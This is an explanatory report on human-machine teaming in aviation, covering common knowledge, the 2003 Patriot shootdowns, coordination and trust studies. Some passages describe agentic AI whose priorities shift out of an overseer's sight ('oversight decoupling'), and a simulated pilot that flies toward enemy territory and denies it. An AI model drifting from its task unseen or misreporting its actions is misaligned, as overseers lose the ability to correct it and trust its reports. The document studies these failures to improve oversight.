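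Halpern and Moses proved that generals who attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, and that they can't gain it when communication is not guaranteed. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern restates the result for a single message, whose delivery can never become common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* states more generally that nothing can become common knowledge over such a channel unless it would also be common knowledge with no communication. This holds even if every messenger gets through, because the generals know that one might not have.

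#### The four notions in the lost-link example

Let φ be the fact that A's lost-link route and B's path north bring the two aircraft within 500 metres of each other. The group consists of the pilot, A and B. The first row of the table describes the original example at second 20. The other rows describe a variant in which the link comes back at second 22 instead of second 40.

| Moment | Distributed (*D*) | Someone (*S*) | Everyone (*E*) | Common (*C*) |
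|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 20, with no link | Yes | No | No | No |
| A's report reaches the pilot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The pilot's warning reaches both aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both aircraft's replies reach the pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

After the last step, the pilot knows that both aircraft know, but neither aircraft knows that its own reply arrived. The pilot could acknowledge the replies, but would then not know whether the acknowledgments arrived, and whoever sends the last message is always left with this doubt.

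The answer depends on who is in the group. Suppose that A's link always fails in both directions at once, and that the group includes the display's computer. The computer could measure how long the link had been silent, and the pilot had the mission plan and B's orders. The pilot and the computer, in the same cockpit, therefore had distributed knowledge of the conflict at second 20 without any help from A.

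The logic idealises its members by assuming that they draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. A busy pilot may have all the facts and still not put them together. For people, then, the definitions give an upper limit on what a group knows from its information.

An assessor can ask which level of knowledge a particular action needs. The pilot's knowledge of this conflict would have been enough to avoid it, because the pilot could have kept B where it was. Knowledge helps much less when the wrong people have it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a lawyer with the carrier strike group saw friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice then called over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread over the next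 few minutes, but no orders followed.

Some actions require more than one team member to be informed. Suppose the pilot wants A and B to swap search areas at the same time. If only one of them gets the order, both end up in the same area. So each should leave only if the other is certain to leave too, which is the generals' problem again.

A designer can avoid it by changing the action. B first moves to an empty holding area and reports its arrival. A then moves into B's old area and reports, and B moves into A's old area. Each aircraft needs to know only that the area it is about to enter is empty. A lost message delays the swap but doesn't put two aircraft in the same place.

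Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that suit actions coordinated within a bounded time, or eventually. These forms are useful when messages always arrive but may be late. They aren't enough for a plan that relies on a message that might never arrive.

Members can also have common knowledge before they set out, just as every licensed driver knows what a red light means. The search team could have had a rule that worked without a link: nobody enters the lost-link route until A has reported that it is elsewhere. The rule would have been built into the aircraft and taught to the pilot.

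### When a member's plans and goals can change

A rule that everyone learned before take-off becomes unreliable if one member can change its own behavior. Researchers in information systems have argued that AI agents strain the whole theory of team awareness in the same way. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended Endsley's theory to teams whose members have defined roles but can exchange them. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) then argued, in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, that agents built on large language models create three further kinds of uncertainty.

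Human teammates face three kinds of uncertainty about an autonomous agent. They can be uncertain about what it will do, because it revises its plan while carrying it out. They can be uncertain about what it produces, because a fluent explanation can have little evidence behind it. They can also be uncertain about what governs it, because a software update, a new permission or its own stored memories can make the same agent act differently from one mission to the next.

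Team-awareness theory assumes that members who keep working together notice and correct their mismatches. Lou and colleagues give three reasons this might fail. An agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow. Each step can look sensible, so the person may not question where the steps are leading. And a correction can become obsolete when the agent's priorities shift.

They propose that assessors look at *projection congruence*, the degree to which the person and the machine predict similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. They also describe *oversight decoupling*, in which a person knows the state of the task but can't see how the agent's decision-making has changed. For example, a pilot and a drone might agree on where every aircraft is after the drone has begun to give more weight to saving fuel than to searching thoroughly. The pilot approves one reasonable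 leg after another and doesn't notice that the search has become patchy.

The proposed remedy is to make an agent stop and ask for permission again at set points, such as before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system.

The 2026 paper is a commentary that ends in research questions. It contains no experiment and considers only one person with one agent. How far it applies to aircraft depends on the software. If a drone's decision rules change only when engineers load a new version, controlling versions and telling the pilots mostly resolves uncertainty about which rules govern it. But pilots already face uncertainty about what the Air Force's new drones will do, because the software chooses manoeuvres to carry out a pilot's general directive.

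*Toward shared situational awareness in human-AI hybrid intelligence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of a decade of work on high-risk aviation, also treats shared awareness as something that teams lose and regain. It concludes that people and AI systems first establish shared awareness by aligning their pictures, and that this awareness then evolves through divergence, negotiation and repair. In the search, the pictures diverged when A turned east. The pilot might have negotiated by asking A a question, and a corrected display might have repaired the shared awareness.

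But somebody can ask such a question only if they notice the divergence and have a working link. Nobody on the search team had noticed, and the team had no working link. A team that can lose contact therefore needs some cue that doesn't depend on the link, such as how long the silence has lasted.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects, a computer that classifies them and a crew that supervises the launchers. The aircraft shared the Patriot's airspace and depended on it to recognise them, though they were not its teammates in any close sense.

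#### The Tornado

On 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado carried an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The Patriot battery queried it and got no reply.

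| Member | What it held to be true | What the Board found |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot computer | The track was an anti-radiation missile, a kind that homes in on radars | The Tornado's descent fitted very broad criteria, based on missiles available worldwide |
| Patriot crew | A missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide | If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed |
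| Tornado crew | Their IFF was on and working | It had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown some faults of that kind |
| Wider network | Coalition aircraft were returning under published procedures | The battery lacked this wider picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the US |

The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Tornado crew flew the published speeds and heights. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could have used it only if they had known about the failure.

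The IFF fault was a case of distributed knowledge. The battery knew its query had gone unanswered, and the Tornado's crew knew they had set their switches correctly. Anyone who knew both facts, and was confident that the battery's equipment was working, could have worked out that the Tornado's IFF had failed. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would bring the two facts together in time to act.

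The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the IFF failure led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the Patriot's crew were not negligent. The RAF Board counted the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and the battery's isolation. The British account is more useful to an assessor because repairing the transponder would have left most of those factors in place.

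The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found similar problems across the air defence system. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships had neither the links to share their tracks routinely nor the means to match them, so a battery could be "very much alone", though people tended to assume that such sharing and matching were routine.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have shown about four friendly aircraft as missiles alongside the nine real ones. At those odds, a crew could not safely treat a missile symbol as knowledge that a missile was there, even if the computer classified nearly every aircraft correctly.

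#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery identified it as a missile too and decided that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident.

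Everyone believed that a missile was coming, so their shared awareness was excellent if measured by agreement. In the terms of the logic, however, nobody knew it, because the belief was false. The reports would have justified that confidence only if the batteries had been unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with radar. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report added little evidence.

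The accounts also differ on the order to fire. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that after the Tornado accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. If Hawley is right, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, which may explain the difference between the accounts. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure, so his model of the task and current roles did not include which decisions the machine was making at that moment.

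Some of the most useful knowledge had been available for years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had fitted the Patriot to its operators, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it. The crews went to war believing the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

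## How team members exchange information and coordinate

Information protects a team only if it reaches someone who can use it in time. The Patriot crews, for example, never learned what the Army's own tests had found.

### The working loop

Coordination is a loop. One member notices something, decides who needs to know, and sends them the information while it is still useful. The receiver updates its situation model and acts. The action changes the situation, which gives the members something new to notice.

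Suppose that during the search for the missing boat, aircraft A meets a strong headwind and will have to go home ten minutes early.

| Step | In the search | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A's computer recalculates how long its fuel will last | The software checks fuel only at waypoints |
| Decide who needs it | The pilot does, because somebody must search the rest of A's area | The designers assumed that only A needed to know its fuel |
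| Send it in time | The report arrives before the pilot commits B elsewhere | The report waits behind a large video file |
| Update | The pilot now expects a gap in the search | The pilot is busy and the message scrolls off the screen |
| Act | The pilot sends B to cover the gap | B is too low on fuel to go |

If one step in the communication loop fails, the sender may never find out. An acknowledgment confirms that a message arrived but not that the receiver understood it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two briefings the US Army uses to check understanding. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and their commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain their plan in detail, including routes and timings, so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding before anyone moves.

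Similarly, a drone ordered to search the eastern half of a bay could send the pilot a drawing of its intended route before setting off. The pilot would then see whether the software had interpreted "eastern half" to include a busy harbour.

### Pushing and pulling

Members can push information by sending it unasked, or pull it by asking for it. A pull takes at least two messages, compared with one for a push, and requires someone to realise that there is something to ask. When A lost its link, the pilot had no reason to ask where A was, because the display already showed a plausible position.

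Pushing information requires the sender to anticipate what a teammate will need, so it depends on the sender's model of that teammate. It also takes up the receiver's attention even when the message isn't useful. A sensible division is to push what the receiver needs but wouldn't think to ask for, and leave the rest available on request.

*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines team situation awareness as an exchange in which the member who has the necessary information supplies it soon enough for the team to cope with an unexpected event. Endsley's definition instead concerns what each member ends up knowing.

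### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona has tested teams in which a machine is one of the members who must send and request information. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulated mission in which a crew of three flies one uncrewed aircraft and photographs targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls height and speed, and the photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator sends the details, the pilot and photographer negotiate a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

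The laboratory turns the timing of these exchanges into a coordination score, κ (the Greek letter kappa):

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Here *I* is when the navigator gives the information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer gives feedback. If these come at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, κ is 90/30, or 3. A score below 1 means that the pilot and photographer negotiated before the navigator gave the information. The score describes a pattern, so a higher number isn't necessarily better.

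An early experiment compared ten crews that spoke over an intercom with ten that used text chat. Chat messages waited an average of 10.5 seconds before the recipient opened them, and shorter delays were associated with better performance. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. Still, with that average delay each way, a question and its answer would take 21 seconds. In that time, an aircraft in the boat search would fly 840 metres, which is more than the 500-metre separation the mission rules required.

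The Air Force Research Laboratory then supplied a synthetic pilot. It ran on ACT-R, a software framework that models human thinking, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Like other systems of its time, it struggled with the variety of ordinary language, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for writing to it.

The main experiment used 30 crews and 70 human participants. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot and ten had a human novice as pilot. In the other ten, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments.

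| Average result | Experimenter as pilot | Novice as pilot | Synthetic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 398 | 249 | 293 |
| Efficiency in processing targets | 939 | 866 | 820 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 854 | 765 | 608 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Status updates | 25.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Repeated requests | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission to last | 17.9 to 12.7 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 5.5 to 5.8 |

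The experiment found no reliable difference in team score between the crews with a synthetic pilot and the novice crews. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with a synthetic pilot performed as well on this measure, but ten crews per group is too few to rule out a moderate gap in either direction. The crews with a synthetic pilot were clearly less efficient at each target, and their team scores fell from the first mission to the last.

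The researchers also describe these crews as pulling information (asking for it) more than pushing it (volunteering it). Their counts support only part of that description. The crews gave the fewest status updates and had the most repeated requests, but they asked fewer questions about each other's status than the other crews. Questions became less frequent with practice in the all-human crews but not in these, perhaps because members of the all-human crews learned to supply information before anyone asked.

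Before the experiment, the synthetic pilot averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software teammates, well above the human novices' score. With human teammates it averaged 608, which was worse than the novices. The earlier score may be the most useful number for an assessor, because testing with predictable partners overstated how well the pilot would work with people.

Four of the 50 missions with the synthetic pilot (8%) have no valid score because the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it correctly. The researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for comparing how the crews normally coordinated, but the pilot's failures to respond are also an important safety finding.

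The crews with an experimenter as pilot did best on nearly every measure, including overcoming "roadblocks", such as a new target that appeared mid-mission. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with a synthetic pilot. Cooke and colleagues suggest that a machine could train its teammates by sending and requesting information as well as the experimenter did. But the experimenter was also a better pilot, so the study can't separate the effects of good communication and good flying.

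The journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), concludes that such an agent could become a full teammate but needs better team-level skills. Later reviews mostly agree about what was missing. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites research in which people communicated more rigidly with an artificial agent on this kind of task than people in all-human teams did with each other, which hurt them when something unexpected happened. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* attributes the weakness to the agents' failure to anticipate.

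### Language models as teammates

Modern language models can understand a teammate's message without a template. The largest experiment with one as a teammate is Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). In October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,234 people to work for 40 minutes with either another person or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Each team wrote and illustrated online advertisements in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent could do everything its partner could except submit an advertisement, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

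People paired with the agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people paired with another person. Human pairs still made more in total because they had two people. Independent raters preferred the text from the human-AI teams and the images from the human pairs. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two groups performed about equally well.

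People paired with the agent also made 73% fewer direct edits and delegated 17% more of the writing, but they sent 56% more messages. A larger share of these messages dealt with the task, such as instructions and plans, and a smaller share was social. If the same happened in a cockpit, a more capable drone could increase the communication its pilot has to handle.

The workspace also made part of the loop unnecessary. The partners never had to tell the agent what was on the screen, because every ten seconds the software gave it the current text, the image and the chat history and prompted it to consider acting. A pilot and a distant drone share such a view only when their link is working.

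*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI. They improved even when the AI was weaker than a typical person, and on problems that the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice and the person could not reply, people gained nothing on the problems the AI got wrong. Being able to question an answer may help people correct it, but because the results come from separate datasets, something other than the conversation could explain the difference.

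The same paper finds that people adapt to the AI, but current models do not yet adapt to the person. Other kinds of software can adapt, such as the agent tested in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which is not based on a language model and adjusts to its partner's strategy. In an experiment with 119 people, teams scored higher with this agent than with either of two comparison agents.

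More communication can hurt a team's performance, even when all its members are machines. *TextCraft* (2026) set teams of language models against each other in a strategy game where each player saw only part of the map. One team could chat, and an otherwise identical team had to play in silence. Chat made the strongest team worse. Its players' messages were sound, but they agreed on poor plans, such as saving for a costly expansion while the enemy closed in. Timing also mattered. When the players could exchange messages before choosing their orders, the same team's record on one kind of map rose from 0 of 8 to 5 of 8, but this required a second run of the model at every step of the game.

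Those games had no human players, so they provide no evidence about human workload. They suggest that fluent language solves only part of the coordination problem, because team members can understand each other perfectly and still agree on a bad plan.

### Does the combination beat its better half?

Good communication is worth the effort only if the team achieves something its members could not. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI, most of which predated today's generative systems. They asked whether the person does better with the AI than alone, and whether the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first augmentation and the second synergy.

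The same researchers have now built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results as of 26 October 2026. These results cover only generative AI and come from almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
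| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last two rows give Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average combination outperforms about 70% of people working alone, and −0.35 means that it outperforms about 36% of results from the better partner alone.

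In the 2024 results, human-AI teams tended to gain performance when the person was better than the AI and lose it when the AI was better. A person who sometimes overrules a better AI will worsen the result. Teams also lost performance on decisions but gained on creative work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant newer AI was reducing the loss, but the 2026 results are evidence against this.

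*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports a gain of 16 to 24 points over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues would call this augmentation, so the paper doesn't contradict them despite its title.

Results varied enormously between experiments, which the averages don't show. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their automated process may misread studies, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The results are a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either would alone, but they can't be used to predict how well a particular cockpit will work.

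The comparison also doesn't suit teams with a hard dependency, because it assumes that either partner could do the whole job alone. In the search, the pilot can't see what A's camera captures, and A has no authority to decide whether an object is the missing boat. It would be better to compare that team with another way of organising the search, such as using a second crewed aircraft. Experiments that compare average scores also reveal little about rare and dangerous combinations of actions.

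In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People's improvement over working alone was also larger when the AI gave explanations. Both patterns are relevant to design, but neither proves cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 results. It found that explanations were associated with positive synergy when people learned afterwards whether the AI had been right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. People need that feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

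### Showing the plan without flooding the pilot

Agent transparency means showing people what a machine intends and why. It has three layers, which roughly follow Endsley's levels of awareness. The first is the machine's plan, the second is its reasoning, and the third is the outcome it projects and how uncertain that is. If A proposes to search the north of its area next, its display might show:

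- Plan: the route north, starting in one minute.
- Reasoning: the current has probably carried the boat that way.
- Projection: 20 minutes to finish, with a 70% chance of doing so before fuel runs low.

Each layer lets the pilot catch a different mistake. The route might cross B's path, the current might have changed since the forecast, or a 30% chance of leaving the area unfinished might be too high.

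Lyons and colleagues describe IMPACT, an Air Force system that lets one operator direct several uncrewed vehicles. The operator chooses a "play", a named manoeuvre that expresses a general aim, as a coach does in American football. Software agents identify the vehicles that could carry it out and display the options. The operator can change any part of a play while it runs, and the system reassigns vehicles to keep to the original aim. The operator can also let the agents respond automatically to events agreed in advance.

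Reviewing transparency information takes time, and the total grows with the number of vehicles. Suppose each drone proposes a new plan every two minutes, and a pilot needs 5 seconds to check only the plan or 15 seconds to check all three layers.

| Drones | Plan only | All three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 seconds in every 120 | 45 seconds in every 120 |
| 8 | 40 seconds in every 120 | 120 seconds in every 120 |

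These figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate is hard to avoid. With eight drones per pilot, one of the ratios proposed for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a fully informed pilot would have no time left to fly.

Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 that operators already face "a massive cognitive load" and that connecting more sensors could overwhelm them with data. Cropsey wants drones to work like a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He thinks decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be largely intuitive for the person in the middle of the fight. He also wants the services to make their mistakes in simulation first.

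His warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from the office that buys these aircraft. The comparison with a phone is less convincing, because a phone can hide nearly everything when its owner can usually try again after a mistake. The display in the search was also simple, but it showed A's route as one line and did not show that the line was out of date.

A display can be both simple and safe if its designers choose carefully what it shows without being asked. It could interrupt the pilot when two paths conflict, when a drone departs from an approved plan, or when a reported position is too old to rely on. The drone's reasoning could stay hidden until the pilot asks for it. Simulation would also help, because it can show pilots after each run whether a drone's explanation was right, and the reanalysis found that this feedback matters.

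### Checking one another's work

A display can't warn about a fault that nobody has detected. If a drone's software overestimates its battery charge, the drone will promptly relay that estimate and report no problem, so someone else has to check the charge.

Checking can also fail. In the Penn State simulation of 60 cookie-delivery flights, no monitoring scheme caught the degraded battery perfectly. Neogi and colleagues give several reasons, which correspond closely to steps in the working loop.

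The first reason is that the information an agent needs may be split between team members. To catch the bad battery before take-off, an agent must compare the battery's charge with the energy the next flight needs. If one agent has the charge reading and another has the flight plan, neither can compare them until one sends its information to the other.

Timing is a second obstacle. An early check may come before the battery is noticeably weak, and a late one may come after the drone has left. The best time to check is just before departure, but the agents are busiest then, so an agent must be able to interrupt its work to check on time.

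An agent's findings also depend on its standard of comparison. It might check whether the drone has enough energy to finish its flight, or whether the battery behaves as an ideal model predicts. A slightly worn battery could pass the first check and fail the second. A stricter standard catches more faults but flags more healthy drones.

Neogi and colleagues don't give detection rates, so we can't tell from their account which scheme was best. A hypothetical rate illustrates the trade-off. If one of the 60 flights is unsafe and a check wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about three false alarms for each real one. Each alarm delays a delivery while someone investigates, and after enough false alarms people may stop investigating carefully.

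Checks add workload and data traffic even when none of them raises an alarm. If each check took a person 20 seconds, checking every flight once would take 20 minutes on a day with 60 flights, and operators would have the least time to spare during the busiest periods. Designers who rely on an operator to monitor the system therefore have to provide the data, reserve time for the checks and decide what the operator should compare the data with.

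### Machines secretly played by people

Many experiments on human-autonomy teams contain no autonomous machine. In a *Wizard of Oz* study, a hidden person plays the machine while participants believe it is real. Cooke explains on a slide from a talk that the method lets the team's needs drive the development of the technology, instead of the other way round. Researchers can also study a teammate that nobody can build yet and make it fail in the same way for every team.

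In the search and rescue experiment *When robots reshape teams*, a mission commander and a safety officer worked with a navigator who was either a person or a robot. An experimenter ran the robot and chose its advice from a recorded list. Both kinds of navigator gave the same information, and only when a participant asked for it with a set phrase. This let the researchers compare how people responded to a robot and to a person. But because the design made performance equal and prevented the navigator from offering information unprompted, the experiment couldn't show whether a robot helps or anticipates what people need.

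Believing that a teammate is a machine may be enough to change how people work. Cooke and colleagues ran an experiment in which all 20 pilots were human, but half the crews were told that theirs was synthetic. Those crews gave their teammates 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews. The researchers read this as a wish to control the machine, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Members who believed the pilot was synthetic also rated it more highly, and that difference was reliable. Afterwards, 90% of them said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human, though the question itself may have suggested the idea. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI* reports on interviews with 46 all-human teams, some of whom thought they were working with autonomous agents, and found differences in how they described their teamwork.

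Studies in which a hidden person plays the machine are better evidence about people than about teams. They can show how someone treats a supposed machine, including how trust relates to performance. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, examined that relationship using a hidden human pilot. Because a person interprets the orders, these studies can't show how often a real machine would misunderstand them.

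AutoAnalysis avoids the problem by excluding Wizard of Oz studies. Its evidence comes from real AI systems, but the tasks come from many fields, and few resemble flying. The aircraft experiments use tasks closer to the real job, but students perform them in a simulator, often for a single day and with no lives at risk.

A hidden human playing the synthetic pilot also makes only scripted mistakes, so this setup would miss unscripted failures like those in four missions where the real synthetic pilot stopped answering its crew.

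## Trust between people and machine teammates

When a synthetic pilot stops answering, its crew have to decide how much to rely on it for the rest of the mission. They can't inspect its software or take over the flying. Their decision depends partly on how much they trust the pilot, and that trust may not match what it can do.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later studies still draw on, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting a drone's route or leaving it to search alone. Trustworthiness is how far the machine's capabilities justify trust in the conditions at hand.

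Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, but doesn't fully determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust a route planner but steer by hand because the planner takes too long to set up. Another pilot may distrust the planner but use it because they are too busy to plan a route themselves. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence, their term for reliance, and found that it was quite low on average.

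Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities *overtrust* and trust that falls short of them *distrust*. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

A single overall level of trust can hide bad calibration. Suppose aircraft A spots 95% of boats in calm water and 55% in rough water, and the pilot expects 75% in both. The pilot is right on average but wrong in each condition. To describe such problems, Lee and See define *resolution* as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* as how far it attaches to particular functions or moments. A pilot with good resolution and specificity might leave A's navigation alone but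 check its detections when the sea gets rough.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is easier to measure than trust. Suppose a drone proposes 100 actions during training flights, and instructors later judge 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| Proposed action | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

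The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong actions that the pilot accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right actions that the pilot rejects, 12 out of 80, or 15%.

The pilot accepted 12 of the drone's 20 wrong proposals. An assessor who compared only the pilot's 80% acceptance rate with the drone's 80% accuracy would miss this and think the pilot's reliance was well calibrated. The pilot made the correct decision in 76 of the 100 cases, accepting 68 right proposals and rejecting 8 wrong ones, while accepting everything would have produced 80 correct decisions. Published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance need some care for a similar reason. Both would be 12% here if divided by all 100 proposals, although the pilot accepted 60% of the wrong proposals and rejected 15% of the right ones.

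A more precise method records the person's own judgement before the machine gives its answer. Researchers can then count how often people dropped a wrong answer when the machine was right, and how often they kept a right answer when the machine was wrong. This separates people the machine influenced from people who already agreed with it.

### How trust forms and falls

Before people work with a machine, their trust in it comes from its reputation, training and what it reminds them of. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends surveying people's trust before a mission and telling them where the robot may fail. It warns that someone who thinks of a rescue robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, will misjudge the simple control loops that run it. Defenders of the word "teammate" often cite rescue dogs, but this comparison can mislead people even if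 the word itself is harmless.

Experience then changes trust, though not always to match the machine's performance. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often expect automation to be flawless, so a few errors can make them underestimate a machine that is imperfect but useful. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected trust, but trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even though participants received immediate feedback on their own performance.

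#### Ten missions with a failing pilot

McNeese and colleagues measured how trust changed over a longer period. Twenty-two teams flew ten simulated drone missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Each team had two participants and an experimenter who posed as a synthetic pilot. The researchers made displays fail and had the pilot misunderstand messages. In the last mission, they simulated a cyberattack in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so. Only 41% of the teams dealt with the attack successfully.

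Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. Across all the trust questions, the difference between sessions had a partial eta squared of 0.21, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside. The evidence is weaker than that size suggests, because the results table gives a *p* value of 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes the drop as statistically significant.

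By the second questionnaire, the pilot had misunderstood its crew repeatedly and flown towards the enemy, so the crew was right to trust it less.

The evidence linking trust to performance is also mixed. The researchers sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers. When asked whether they would tell the pilot about their own mistakes, low performers averaged 3.31, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79. The high performers' average was not reliably different from the low performers'. The journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), concludes that trust is important for team performance. The causation could also run the other way, since a team that keeps missing its targets has good reason to trust its pilot less.

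#### Training people to expect failure

If failures are inevitable, designers could warn people in advance. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 60 participants in 30 teams, again with a hidden human as the pilot. Ten teams received calibration training, in which slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. In their practice mission, the pilot answered late so that a researcher could prompt them to try again. Ten others received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by exchanging information promptly. The last ten received only basic training. Every team then flew five missions, four of them with failures.

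Participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" after the first and last missions. Trust held up better in the teams with calibration training, and the effect was large (partial eta squared 0.35). But a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no reliable difference. The teams with calibration training performed no better than those with basic training. Coordination training did help teams overcome more of the pilot's failures, as the researchers had hoped calibration training would.

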